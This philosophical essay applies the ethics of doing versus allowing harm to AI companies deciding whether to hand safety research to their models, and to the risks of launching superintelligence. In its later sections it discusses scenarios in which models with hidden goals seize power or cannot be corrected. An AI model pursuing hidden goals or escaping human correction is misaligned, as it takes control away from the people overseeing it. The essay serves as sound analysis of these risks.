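A company that relies on its own staff rather than an AI for safety research usually seems to allow, rather than cause, the harms the AI would have prevented. This is less obvious when the danger comes from models the company released a year earlier, because the company then resembles someone who has started something harmful and still has time to stop it.

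The standard example comes from the philosopher Jason Hanna, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of it. In the morning, a woman poisons a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. He will die unless she warns him. If she stays silent, what she did in the morning becomes a killing, though her silence is not a second act of killing. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. Her position therefore differs from that of a neighbour who happens to have noticed the poison.

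Hanna uses two tests to find out how bad it is to let one's own earlier act kill someone. In the first, the woman has time either to warn the man or to save five strangers from drowning, but not both. It seems that she must warn the man, even though she ought to save the five if her silence would merely allow his death. This suggests that letting her own earlier act kill someone is worse than merely allowing a death.

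Now suppose that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving down a narrow mountain path where an innocent person lies unconscious. If letting the poison kill five people were as bad as killing five people now, she should run over the one. But it seems wrong for her to do so, so letting herself do harm is not as bad as doing harm now.

### Persson's challenge

Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify both answers. The first depends on a distinction between oneself and others, since the woman must give more weight to a death she has caused than to deaths she hasn't. The second gives special weight to what she does now, since she may not kill even to stop her earlier act from killing more people. Persson asks why the present should matter so much. He also finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of people's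 rights than about everyone's.

Persson also presents the problem as a paradox, which Haji sets out in a review of Persson's *From Morality to the End of Reason*. Your finger is on the trigger of a gun, and you feel a spasm coming that will fire it and kill Vic. You could suppress the spasm. Suppose it would be wrong to kill Vic but permissible to let him be killed. Then you may let the spasm happen. But you would be letting yourself kill him, and if it is wrong to kill him, it is surely wrong to let yourself do it.

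Woollard, reviewing the same book, replies that most defenders of the distinction never meant to permit this. McMahan, for example, holds that someone who caused the need for help doesn't merely let the person die. Woollard finds Persson's questions about the present and the self more interesting. She answers that what I do now has a special status because it is what I am deciding, while I can only limit the effects of what I did before. She thinks my past matters too, because people are permitted to allow harm mainly so that others can't commandeer their bodies and belongings, and it is less of an imposition to make someone protect people from a threat she poses.

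Hanna sees a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describe. Arguments that letting oneself do harm is worse than allowing harm tend to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, and arguments that it is less bad than doing harm tend to imply that it is no worse than allowing harm. One possible answer depends on what the woman would use to save her victims. She may use her own time and effort, which she owes to the man she poisoned before the drowning strangers, but she may not sacrifice the person on the path, regardless of what she did that morning.

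Persson rejects the doing–allowing distinction, so on his view a company should give equal weight to harm it does and harm it allows, no matter who created the danger. But a developer can't use his argument to deny responsibility for its old models and then give extra weight to the harm that deferring might do.

### Old emissions and old models

Unruh (2021), in *Letting Climate Change*, argues that climate change has the same structure as contrived-looking cases like the poisoner's. One of her examples is a government that pays for coal-fired power stations. Fifty years later different people run it, but in an important sense it is the same government. If it could then limit the effects of climate change and chose not to, it would be letting itself do harm. By the same reasoning, an AI company is still responsible for its models after it replaces its chief executive.

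Unruh also thinks our verdicts about the poisoner don't depend on her motive. She may have wanted to kill the man, or been careless, or hidden the poison in the teapot because it was the only place where a worse poisoner wouldn't find it. In each case, it seems that she must warn him before saving the strangers, and that she may not run anyone over to warn him. This matters for AI developers because they can usually say they meant no harm.

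Courts sometimes take the same view. Ziff (1984), in *A Comment on R. v. Miller*, discusses an English squatter who fell asleep while smoking and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. He had done nothing deliberate to start the fire, but a jury convicted him of arson and the House of Lords upheld the conviction. Lord Diplock saw no good reason to excuse someone who creates a danger and then fails to counteract it when he can.

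Under a similar rule in American civil law, a person whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce that risk, even if the conduct was blameless. According to a 2025 article by Nora Freeman Engstrom on the legal website Jotwell, 32 jurisdictions have adopted the rule, though courts seldom apply it. A doctor who fitted a contraceptive device before anyone knew it was dangerous, for example, must warn the patient once the danger becomes clear. A developer that sold a model before discovering a serious fault in it is in much the same moral position, whatever the courts would decide.

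The rule covers only risks that are characteristic of what the person did. Someone who takes a friend to a basketball game doesn't have to look after him if he falls down the stairs, because taking people to games doesn't typically make them fall. This limit helps determine whether the rule covers any contribution a company made to a danger from AI.

A developer contributes to the danger most clearly by building a dangerous model itself. Publishing a method that makes models better at long-term planning can also count, since such methods are typically used by someone to build a dangerous planner. But that other developer chose to build it, which weakens the comparison with the poisoner. A company that trained an engineer who later built a reckless system elsewhere is more like the man with the basketball tickets.

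Taking part in a race is harder to classify. If a company's product launches led its rivals to cut their safety testing, the company helped create the resulting danger, even though the rivals are mainly to blame. The company may reply that its rivals would have cut their testing anyway. If that is true, its launches made little difference, and its special duty is weaker than that of a company that started the race.

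### One danger and three decision makers

Suppose a company has released a model that anyone can download, and it turns out to give real help to people who want to make biological weapons. If humans keep doing the research on containing this danger, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Handing the research to an AI that nobody can adequately check would remove the danger but carry its own 4% risk of catastrophe. A second company started later, and its models have added nothing to the danger. A government licensed both companies' models.

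If the first company does not defer, it lets itself do harm. It may only come close to this, because the people making the weapons also have a choice. Either way, it can't describe keeping the research with humans as merely staying uninvolved. It owes the people it has endangered a larger share of its money, computing power and best researchers than an uninvolved company would. Hanna's first test suggests that it should work on this danger even before projects that would save more lives.

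The latecomer would only be allowing harm. It would still have some responsibility, just as a passer-by should pull a child out of a pond if the person who pushed her in won't, but it may keep more of its resources for other purposes. It may also find it hard to stay uninvolved, because it needs a very capable AI to hand the research to. If building one pushes the first company to hurry, the latecomer will have helped make the situation worse.

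The government's position is closer to the first company's than to the latecomer's, because it approved the model. It is also less able than a private company to claim that it merely allowed what it permitted. It may have issued the licence in good faith on the evidence available, but the doctor who fitted the device also acted in good faith. Unlike either company, the government can forbid further releases of this kind, make the first company pay for defences, and require the latecomer to share useful research. It should find out how much those measures would reduce the 10% before it permits a handoff to deal with the rest.

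### Dangers that nobody in the choice created

People also argue for deferring to AI because it could cure diseases. No AI company created cancer or malaria, so a company that declines to hand its medical research over to AI only allows the deaths that faster research would have prevented. Those deaths are still a strong reason to use AI, but the company's past conduct doesn't make that reason stronger. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help is different because the model's developer contributed to the danger, even if the virus spreads just as a natural one would.

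An argument for a handoff can easily mix danger the developer created with danger it did not. Suppose a company again faces a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does not defer, with 7 percentage points coming from its own models and 3 from a natural epidemic that faster research might stop. The company's models run only on its own computers, so it can remove the 7 points by switching them off. It should then compare the 4% risk from deferring with the remaining 3%, and even someone who gave equal weight to harms caused and harms allowed would refuse to defer.

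If the company created the danger, losing most of its income is a weaker reason not to switch the models off, since this is the kind of sacrifice Woollard thinks people owe to those they have endangered. But if the models also run hospitals, switching them off would harm patients who did not create the danger, and their losses count in full.

### What creating a danger does not permit

One could treat the first company's greater responsibility as a reason to lower its weight *w*. Suppose a harm counts as 1 if a company merely allows it, 3 if it results from the company's own earlier act, and 6 if the company does it now. The latecomer would have a *w* of 6/1 = 6 and would defer only if the risk were below about 1.7%. The first company, which released the dangerous model, would have a *w* of 6/3 = 2 and would defer at any risk below 5%. At a risk of 4%, the first company would defer and the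 latecomer would not.

But the same weights would let the poisoner kill in cases where a passer-by could not. She could run over one innocent person to save three of her victims, since 3 × 3 is more than 6. A passer-by delivering the same warning could run him over only if it would save at least seven. The person lying on the path could fairly ask why poisoning somebody else gives her more right to kill him. Larger weights would change the number of victims she had to save, but she would still have more right to kill than the passer-by. A developer's past should therefore increase what the developer itself must give up, without making it easier to justify putting other people at risk.

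The person on the path would have a weaker complaint if he were also about to drink the tea and her driving improved his chance of survival. Many people outside an AI company may be in that position, since a catastrophe could kill them whether or not the company defers. But improving their chance of survival would be a reason to defer no matter who had created the danger, so it applies equally to the latecomer.

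The poisoner's duty is easy to carry out because a warning harms nobody. Handing safety research over to AI may harm a great many people, so a developer first has to look for a step closer to a warning. It can tell governments exactly what its model helps people do, open its research to outsiders, and stop releasing similar models. Lord Diplock expected Miller to take reasonable steps, such as calling the fire brigade, but not to guarantee that the house would survive.

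Foot's trolley driver has no brakes, so he should steer wherever the trolley will do less harm. A developer that is still running dangerous models can use the same reasoning to justify the less harmful choice only if the models are already beyond its control or switching them off would be just as deadly, because otherwise it could switch them off.

A developer that has already deferred to AI faces a harder problem. It resembles another of Hanna's cases, which Unruh discusses. Last week a woman started a threat that was about to kill five people. Five minutes ago she pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. She can press a second button to cancel the first, which would save that person but let the five die. Hanna thinks that believers in the doing–allowing distinction must tell her to press the second button, because they think she should never have pressed the first. Unruh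 replies that they could equally tell her not to press it, because the five are now safe and she would be endangering them again. Similarly, a company that wrongly handed over research in order to contain the danger from its own models might have to restore that danger to end the one created by the handover.

Unruh then adds a third button, which the woman could have pressed in advance to disable the second. If people ought to reverse their wrong decisions, they presumably ought not to make those decisions irreversible. By that reasoning, a developer that is unsure whether handing its research to an AI is permissible should keep enough trained staff to take the research back, even if the AI does it better and the staff have nothing else to do.

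## Launching superintelligence compared with risky surgery

Old age, like cancer and malaria, is a danger that no AI company created. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that old age gives people now alive a strong reason to accept the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted could probably cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Bostrom, who has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, compares building one to heart surgery, whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation his disease will soon kill him.

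Launching a superintelligence would be deference on the largest possible scale, because nobody could count on correcting it afterwards. If it caused harm by doing its work badly, then on most accounts of the doing–allowing distinction, whoever launched it would have done that harm rather than allowed it.

### How much risk the arithmetic allows

In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. If it never does, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). A successful launch would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that risk for life would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If *x* is the probability of failure,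 launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently *x* < 1 − 40/1,400.

The cut-off is about 97%.

This calculation gives harm done and harm allowed the same weight. A failed launch takes from each person the 40 years they would otherwise have had. Never launching denies each person 1,360 extra years, if the launch would have succeeded. Someone who counts the first loss *w* times as heavily as the second launches only if

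*w* × 40 × *x* < 1,360 × (1 − *x*).

Setting *w* to 1 gives 97% again. Bostrom also considers a more modest outcome, in which success adds only 20 years, and the last column of the table uses 20 in place of 1,360.

| Weight *w* | Highest acceptable risk if success means 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success means 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 5 | 87% | 9% |
| 20 | 63% | 2.4% |

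When the prize is 1,400 years of life, the model permits a launch that would probably kill everyone, even if taking a year of life is weighted as 20 times as bad as failing to provide one. Refusing to launch at a 10% risk would require a weight above 306. Many people would refuse at that risk, but few of them can think the weight is that high. Either they reject something else in the model, or they don't think of the rule against killing as a multiplier on harms.

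They might value the later centuries less. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this caution. But applying the degree of caution he takes from health economics to the simple model lowers the cut-off only from 97% to about 93%.

### What changes if humanity can wait

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk. In his next model, humanity can delay the launch while researchers make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by 5% of its current level each year. Under his formula, the best choice is to wait about nine years, until the risk has fallen to 32%. Extending the formula to someone with a weight of 20 gives a wait of about 17 years and a launch at 21%.

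In this example, being able to wait lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 32% for someone who weights the two harms equally. That is a bigger change than a weight of 20 makes when the only choice is now or never. A person horrified by the 97% may be objecting mainly to the false assumption that waiting is not an option.

In more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research would go fastest just after a superintelligence exists but before its full release, because researchers could then test the actual system and use its help. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He also shows that letting the launch date depend on safety test results is better than fixing it in advance.

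He concludes that none of this implies a particular policy, because nobody can choose a launch date and a clumsy pause could move the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban. He also considers only the interests of people who already exist.

### Why a person's refusal might outweigh others' gain

One reason for a weight above 1 comes from Quinn, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A man is trapped on a road, and a driver can save five people only by crushing him. If morality treated killing and letting die alike, the driver would be allowed to crush the man whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. If he stood to lose more, he would be safe, but only because of that comparison, and his refusal would make no difference. Quinn concludes that the man's body would then belong to the community, because it is his only if his say over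 it can override the greater needs of others.

Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why rights against being harmed in particular should take priority. Giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also give people a say over something.

Woollard tries to fill the gap with the idea of imposition. If someone may crush me to save five others, the needs of those five intrude on my body. If I must go to the rescue whenever five people need me, I don't get to decide what to do with it. She argues that my body is mine only if I am protected from both intrusions. That protection requires a rule against doing harm and a permission to allow it, so on her view the doing–allowing distinction is not an arbitrary division of rights.

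Quinn's principle is meant to limit greater-good arguments like Bostrom's. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds, and certainly not because other patients would benefit. But neither Quinn nor Woollard gives a value for the weight *w*, and their arguments don't make it depend on how many years the victim has left, so a man with five years to live has as much right not to be crushed as a man with fifty.

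*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that the difference between doing and allowing does not matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. A woman dying of heart disease loses her life just as surely as one killed by an AI. Quinn can answer that she has an interest in controlling what others do to her, as well as in staying alive. That seems right, but most people would not accept a much greater chance of death to protect this control. The argument from ownership is therefore strongest when others impose a risk on someone for their own benefit, and weakest when she would choose the risk herself.

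### The patient who has not agreed

Quinn's principle gives people a say over what is done to them, so they can also consent to harm. A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient has consented, but nobody has asked humanity to consent to the launch of superintelligence.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. He asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. The reward is far smaller than the one Bostrom describes, so the example can't show that launching superintelligence would be a bad bet. However, the driver asks before risking his passengers' lives, which a developer launching superintelligence might not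 do.

In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers excessive. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority still can't consent on behalf of the rest. If 60% of 8 billion people agreed, 3.2 billion would not have, and patients on a heart ward may not vote to operate on someone who hasn't agreed to surgery. But if every person had a veto, one healthy objector could keep a cure from everyone who was dying. Woollard's argument gives the objector some support, since the dying have no general right to have others risk their own lives to save them. A worldwide vote would make a launch much more legitimate, as citizens' control over the law helps make a drug regulator's decisions legitimate, but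 unlike surgery on willing patients, the launch would still put people at risk who hadn't agreed to it.

### People with little to gain

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long, so they should generally want an earlier launch. If success means 1,400 years of life, the highest acceptable risk varies little, from 99.6% for someone with five years left to 96% for someone with 60. But if success would add only 20 years to each life, those limits fall to 80% and 25%.

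Bostrom adds that a policy giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. That priority would be a good reason to spend more on the old and sick, but it is less clear that this permits exposing a healthy 20-year-old to a risk that only the old have reason to accept.

Other people might not want a longer life. Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup, full at about 70, after which extra years add little. He replies that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker support for gambling on superintelligence, since people unwilling to trade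 more than a month for good health may be just as unwilling to risk all the time they have left.

Häggström suspects that most people would find the bargain absurd. He expects they would be bewildered if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this guess. If he is right, a planner who launched anyway would have to claim to know people's interests better than they do. He opposes this kind of paternalism, though not all paternalism. Other critics have similarly objected that in the surgery comparison a planner picks the date of the operation without considering the patient's wishes.

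Those wishes often concern other people. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. But many people also care whether anyone will be alive in 500 years, and nothing in the model balances that.

### People who do not exist yet

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Critics have pointed out that the simple model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Either way, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would think the plan monstrous, even though, unlike the gamble, it guarantees survivors who could have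 children.

There are reasons to judge the two plans differently. The second produces terrible inequality, and if it worked by sending out killers, it would clearly involve doing harm. But neither reason explains why the first plan should be acceptable, and it looks worse if future generations matter.

Counting them changes the arithmetic more than any plausible *w*. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out if it never launches superintelligence, and a successful launch would remove that danger. Let *V* be the value of everyone who might live later, measured in life-years for each person now alive. Launching is then better when

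(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *V*) > 40 + 0.9 × *V*.

The cut-off is still 97% if *V* is 0, but it falls to about 21% if *V* is 10,000 and approaches 10% as *V* grows further. Someone who cares mainly about the long future should launch only if launching is less likely to end humanity than not launching, whatever happens to life expectancy in the meantime.

This is a reason to count the harm from a failed launch as larger, but not to give harm done more weight than harm allowed. Quinn and Woollard argue for that extra weight as a way to protect people's bodies and belongings, which people who never come to exist don't have.

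Philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future people matters. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions. Equivalence views hold that extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, which here means the deaths of those alive. Further-loss views add the loss of everything that would have come later, and pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity did end. Only further-loss views support a large *V*. Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation*, raises a doubt even for people who care about the future. Longtermists think the enormous number of possible future people gives us a compelling reason to help them, but Curran argues that this conflicts with a plausible reluctance to let many weak claims together outweigh strong ones.

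### Whether the rule against harm would forbid buying milk

The long future is also a problem for defenders of the doing–allowing distinction. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that the distinction implies we should do as little as possible.

The argument begins with a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for rolling them. A roll below the average saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. Someone who weights the two outcomes equally has little reason to refuse, but most defenders of the doing–allowing distinction would say that the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of taking one.

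Driving to the supermarket for milk resembles rolling those dice. Your car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person will affect whom many others meet and when they have children, and the changes spread. Over the centuries, some people will die in crashes that would not have happened if you had stayed at home, and others will escape crashes that would have killed them.

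Suppose one drive to buy milk eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. If the deaths you cause have a weight of 1, these cancel out and you may make the trip. If they have a weight of 5, the trip counts as 5,000 deaths against 1,000, which rules out the trip. If you stay home, other people will die in crashes, but the extra weight doesn't apply because you will only have allowed those deaths.

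MacAskill and Mogensen need one more premise, because someone who drives actively causes the benefits as well as the harms. This premise, which they call the Harm Benefit Asymmetry, is that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. Defenders of the doing–allowing distinction usually accept it, since they need it to explain why a driver may not run over one person to rescue five.

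The conclusion is absurd, as MacAskill and Mogensen intend. They also try to rule out the obvious ways of avoiding it. We can't ignore every harm whose probability is below some fixed level, because a rule that let us ignore a button's chance, just under that level, of killing one person would also make us ignore the same chance of killing a million. Nor can we say that other people's choices always break the connection between an act and a harm, because it seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator even if he would otherwise buy them elsewhere. A long and obscure causal chain doesn't help either. If a conjuror tells you that pressing a button will start an unimaginably complex process that ends with the death of a man in the front row, you still kill him by pressing it.

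Their own solution is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the far future, which could give people strong enough reasons to act. Most defenders of the doing–allowing distinction would find that unwelcome, because they value the distinction partly for leaving people free to live their own lives.

A strict rule against doing harm therefore does not favor refusing AI. A company that leaves its research to humans also hires staff, delays traffic and changes who is born. If *w* applied to every harm an action eventually caused, the company could not permissibly operate.

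### Limiting the rule to people put at greater risk

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a less costly reply. Where an action doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk of suffering harm, she argues, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In those cases *w* is 1. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's one-line summary has this the wrong way round.)

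The trip for milk passes her test. Somebody may die because of it in 200 years, but as far as anyone can tell, it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. The driver may therefore treat the unforeseeable deaths and rescues as cancelling out, and decide based on whether they want milk. Someone who plans to run over a man on the road greatly increases that man's risk of death, so the rule against killing him applies in full.

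MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar defence because of an example of Kamm's. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will prevent it from stopping for a pedestrian whenever running him over would save more patients inside. Suppose the town has 100,000 people, and each year the ambulance would save ten patients and kill two pedestrians. If everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, the purchase lowers everyone's annual risk of death by 8 in 100,000. MacAskill and Mogensen think that buying the ambulance would still be impermissible. They add that this holds even if the town wants it for some innocent reason, or if every car is driverless anyway.

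The example is a serious problem for anyone who looks only at risks beforehand. When the ambulance reaches the pedestrian, his risk is no longer 2 in 100,000, and he could fairly complain that he is about to die for other people. But judging only by what finally happens has its own cost, since almost any useful policy will leave somebody worse off. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*, looks for a synthesis of the two standards. (Contractualism is the view that we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect.)

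The ambulance differs from most proposals to defer to AI because its makers have built in a rule for sacrificing people it can detect. An AI that kills by mistake follows no such rule. Unruh's test seems safest to apply to harms of that kind.

### Two tests for deferring to AI

Suppose again that keeping safety research with humans carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and deferring to an AI carries a 4% risk. Deferring lowers everyone's chance of dying in the catastrophe from 10% to 4%, so it passes Unruh's test and *w* should be 1. The case resembles that of the vaccinated child, who bore both risks.

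Passing the test doesn't amount to consent. But while a hospital can respect one patient's refusal without endangering anyone else, stopping the handoff would leave other people at a greater risk that they hadn't agreed to either, just as banning safer driverless cars would.

Bostrom's surgery comparison fits a handoff meant to prevent a catastrophe better than it fits the launch he describes, which is meant to let people live longer. Suppose a launch has a 50% risk of killing a 20-year-old who could otherwise expect another 60 years. It raises her remaining life expectancy to about 700 years, but it also raises her chance of dying this year from under 0.1% to at least 50%. Unruh's condition concerns the risk of harm, so the launch seems to fail it if an early death counts as the harm, and a weight above 1 then applies again. The Harm Benefit Asymmetry may also count against the launch, since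 1,300 more years look more like a benefit than like rescue from harm.

A handoff may also lower the average risk while raising it for some people. Suppose the danger of not deferring to AI is an engineered epidemic, and 1% of the world's 8 billion people live in places so remote that they would probably escape it. A misaligned AI would kill them along with everyone else.

| | Number of people | Risk if humans keep the work | Risk if the AI does it |
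|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 7.92 billion | 10% | 4% |
| People in remote places | 80 million | 1% | 4% |
| Average | | 9.9% | 4% |

The people in remote places can object that their risk has quadrupled for the sake of others. *“First, do no harm”?* discusses a similar objection to screening healthy people for disease. Screening leads to needless diagnoses and treatments, so a programme whose benefits outweigh its harms overall might still break the principle of doing no harm. The paper argues for considering how a policy affects each individual's prospects, which an average can't show.

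Read strictly, Unruh's condition fails if even one person's risk goes up. Among 8 billion people, someone's risk will nearly always rise, so the rule would again apply to almost any handoff. A more workable version would give extra weight only to the harm that falls on people whose risk rises. Here, deferring adds 2.4 million expected deaths in remote places and prevents about 475 million elsewhere. Someone who gives the added deaths a weight of 5 would count them as 12 million and still defer. Only a weight above 198 would rule out deferring.

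### When enough is at stake

Many people who accept a rule against killing think it no longer applies when enough lives are at stake. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* describes a view on which killing one person to save three is wrong because the benefit is too small relative to the harm, but killing one to save billions is permissible. A rule with no such limit would have to forbid the handoff to protect a single person in a remote place.

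If the rule does give way, the threshold might be a ratio of people saved to people killed. A person's right not to be killed doesn't weaken as they have fewer years left, so a defender of Quinn's view has reason to count people rather than life-years. In expectation, a launch of superintelligence with risk *x* would kill a share *x* of humanity and save a share 1 − *x* from dying of old age at the usual time. If the rule requires at least five people saved for each one killed, the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 6, or about 17%. If it requires 20, the limit is just under 5%, and if it requires 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%. These limits fit most people's reluctance much better than the 63% that a weight of 20 allowed when we counted life-years.

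In another version, the rule no longer applies once enough lives are at stake, whatever the ratio. If we set aside Unruh's argument and count every death from deferring as harm done, the two versions disagree about the handoff that lowers everyone's risk from 10% to 4%. Deferring would prevent 800 million expected deaths and cause 320 million. That is only 2.5 people saved for each one killed, so someone who requires five must refuse. But deferring would also mean 480 million fewer expected deaths, which is surely enough to meet any threshold based on numbers alone.

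The second version has the awkward result that a driver may not kill one man to save five, but a company may sacrifice 320 million people to save 800 million. Its defenders can answer that a moral rule has lost its point if following it means 480 million more deaths. They can also limit the exception to preventing disasters, so that the rule may be broken to avert extinction but not in the hope of letting people live for centuries. Bostrom would reply that 170,000 deaths a day is a disaster, and that people don't see it as one only because it has always been happening.

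## An AI company deciding whether to hand safety work to its models

An AI company is more likely to make hundreds of small decisions, about which tasks its models may do and who reads the results, than one large decision like that of Bostrom's planner. Researchers who wrote about these decisions in 2026 disagree about whether companies will rely on their models too much or too little, and some expect both.

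### Deferring in a hurry

Redwood Research considers a company that has little time before a rival or some other outside danger overtakes it. Redwood would much prefer that the company buy more time, but if it can't, Redwood thinks its best option is probably to defer to its AIs on almost everything, despite huge risks. Redwood doesn't defend this claim at length, but its account of how a rushed handoff could succeed provides much of the argument.

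The first AIs could be imperfect, as long as they were honest and sensible enough to make their successors more so. Later generations would then correct the remaining faults. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but unsure how good the first AIs must be. Given a good start, it tentatively puts the chance that the AIs would cope with later dangers above 90%, even if the company were only about a month ahead, which implies that most of the danger lies in the start.

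The company therefore has to divide its lead. If it is three months ahead and spends two of them preparing the handoff, its AIs have one month left for everything else. The company could also use the time to train stronger models, but Redwood expects those to be harder to oversee and more likely to have hidden goals. Redwood recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, which might already work 30 times as fast as people.

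Supporters of early handoff sometimes estimate how fast safety work must go. If a rival is three months from an AI that can rapidly improve itself, and dealing with that safely would take human researchers between 25 and 125 years, the company has to work at 100 to 500 times the normal speed. If people insist on understanding everything the AIs do, they might reach 10 times. But these figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. If the research needed only five years of human work, 20 times the normal speed would be enough, and a company that kept checking the AIs' work would have some chance of finishing.

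Handing over early also has a disadvantage that this calculation leaves out. The rival might suffer a setback or governments might intervene, and either could make deferring unnecessary. A company that defers in the first month to an AI with hidden goals loses that chance.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disputes the premise that nobody can gain time. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AIs helping. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

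Redwood and Lifland both want more time, so they disagree mostly about what to do without it. A company can easily treat the lack of time as outside its control when its own choices are part of the cause. If three companies each refuse to slow down because the other two won't, each can truthfully say that it has no time.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

The AI Futures Project expects most companies to make the trust handoff too early and the decision handoff too late. It expects them to put AIs in a position to seize power while the risk is still too high, and to keep people in charge of decisions long after human involvement mostly slows things down. For a while, AIs might control their own data centres and be free to improve themselves, but still need human approval to act on problems they could solve. The public would then face the danger of powerful AI without getting much of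 its help.

The forecasters aren't confident that this would be a mistake. They compare it to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate might be completely honest and obedient but have such different priorities that the board would be unwise to let her run the charity as she sees fit.

Omission bias could explain why a company would be late to trust AI with decisions, since a manager who gives up a decision knows she is doing it. It doesn't explain why a company would trust AI too early. One explanation is that people hand over trust without noticing. An engineer gives an AI agent access to another system so that it can finish a job, and a colleague does the same the next day. An executive who still approves every important decision may believe her company has not deferred to AI, even if she bases each approval on a briefing that an AI wrote.

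The project first circulated this view as a draft. One response was that a company might be right to trust its AIs despite a serious chance that they had hidden goals, because the alternatives could be worse. The author agreed that this was possible but objected to making it seem normal, and argued that although people will probably trust untrustworthy AIs, that is no reason to treat this as reasonable.

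Despite this objection, deferring to the models is still safer if it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and not deferring carries 30%. But a company that has already accepted the 20% risk has less reason to avoid a situation where those are its only options. Its acceptance can also put other companies in a worse position, because they now expect it to hand over safety work early and may rush to do the same. The company can reduce this problem by saying in advance what conditions would lead it to defer and what it is doing to prevent them.

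In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a much larger handoff, and not just as an emergency measure. AIs would make most high-stakes decisions for humanity and would change their values in response to moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they could become more virtuous than people, as well as smarter and faster, and that most of the future's potential value depends on hard ethical questions that people would probably get wrong or ignore.

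Before these AIs took over, there should be strong evidence that they have no hidden goals, and they should have stable preferences, skill in philosophy and a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. A rushed handoff would not meet most of these conditions. Even so, Bentham's Bulldog is wary of short-term measures to prevent a handoff, because they make it less likely that one will ever happen.

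Redwood instead wants its AIs to stay open to human correction and to let people decide long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AIs with electing representatives, but voters can dismiss their representatives. If humanity gave up the power to dismiss its AIs, it would have to be right about their judgment the first time. An AI that may revise its values is also harder to test, because it may later act on different values from the ones it had during the test. The case for a temporary handoff in an emergency therefore gives little support to a permanent one.

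### When deference is the default

If not deferring to models means doing nothing, omission bias should make managers defer too little. That fairly describes a company considering its first handoff, but companies seldom automate their work in one step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A change like that can happen through thousands of small choices, without anyone deciding on the result.

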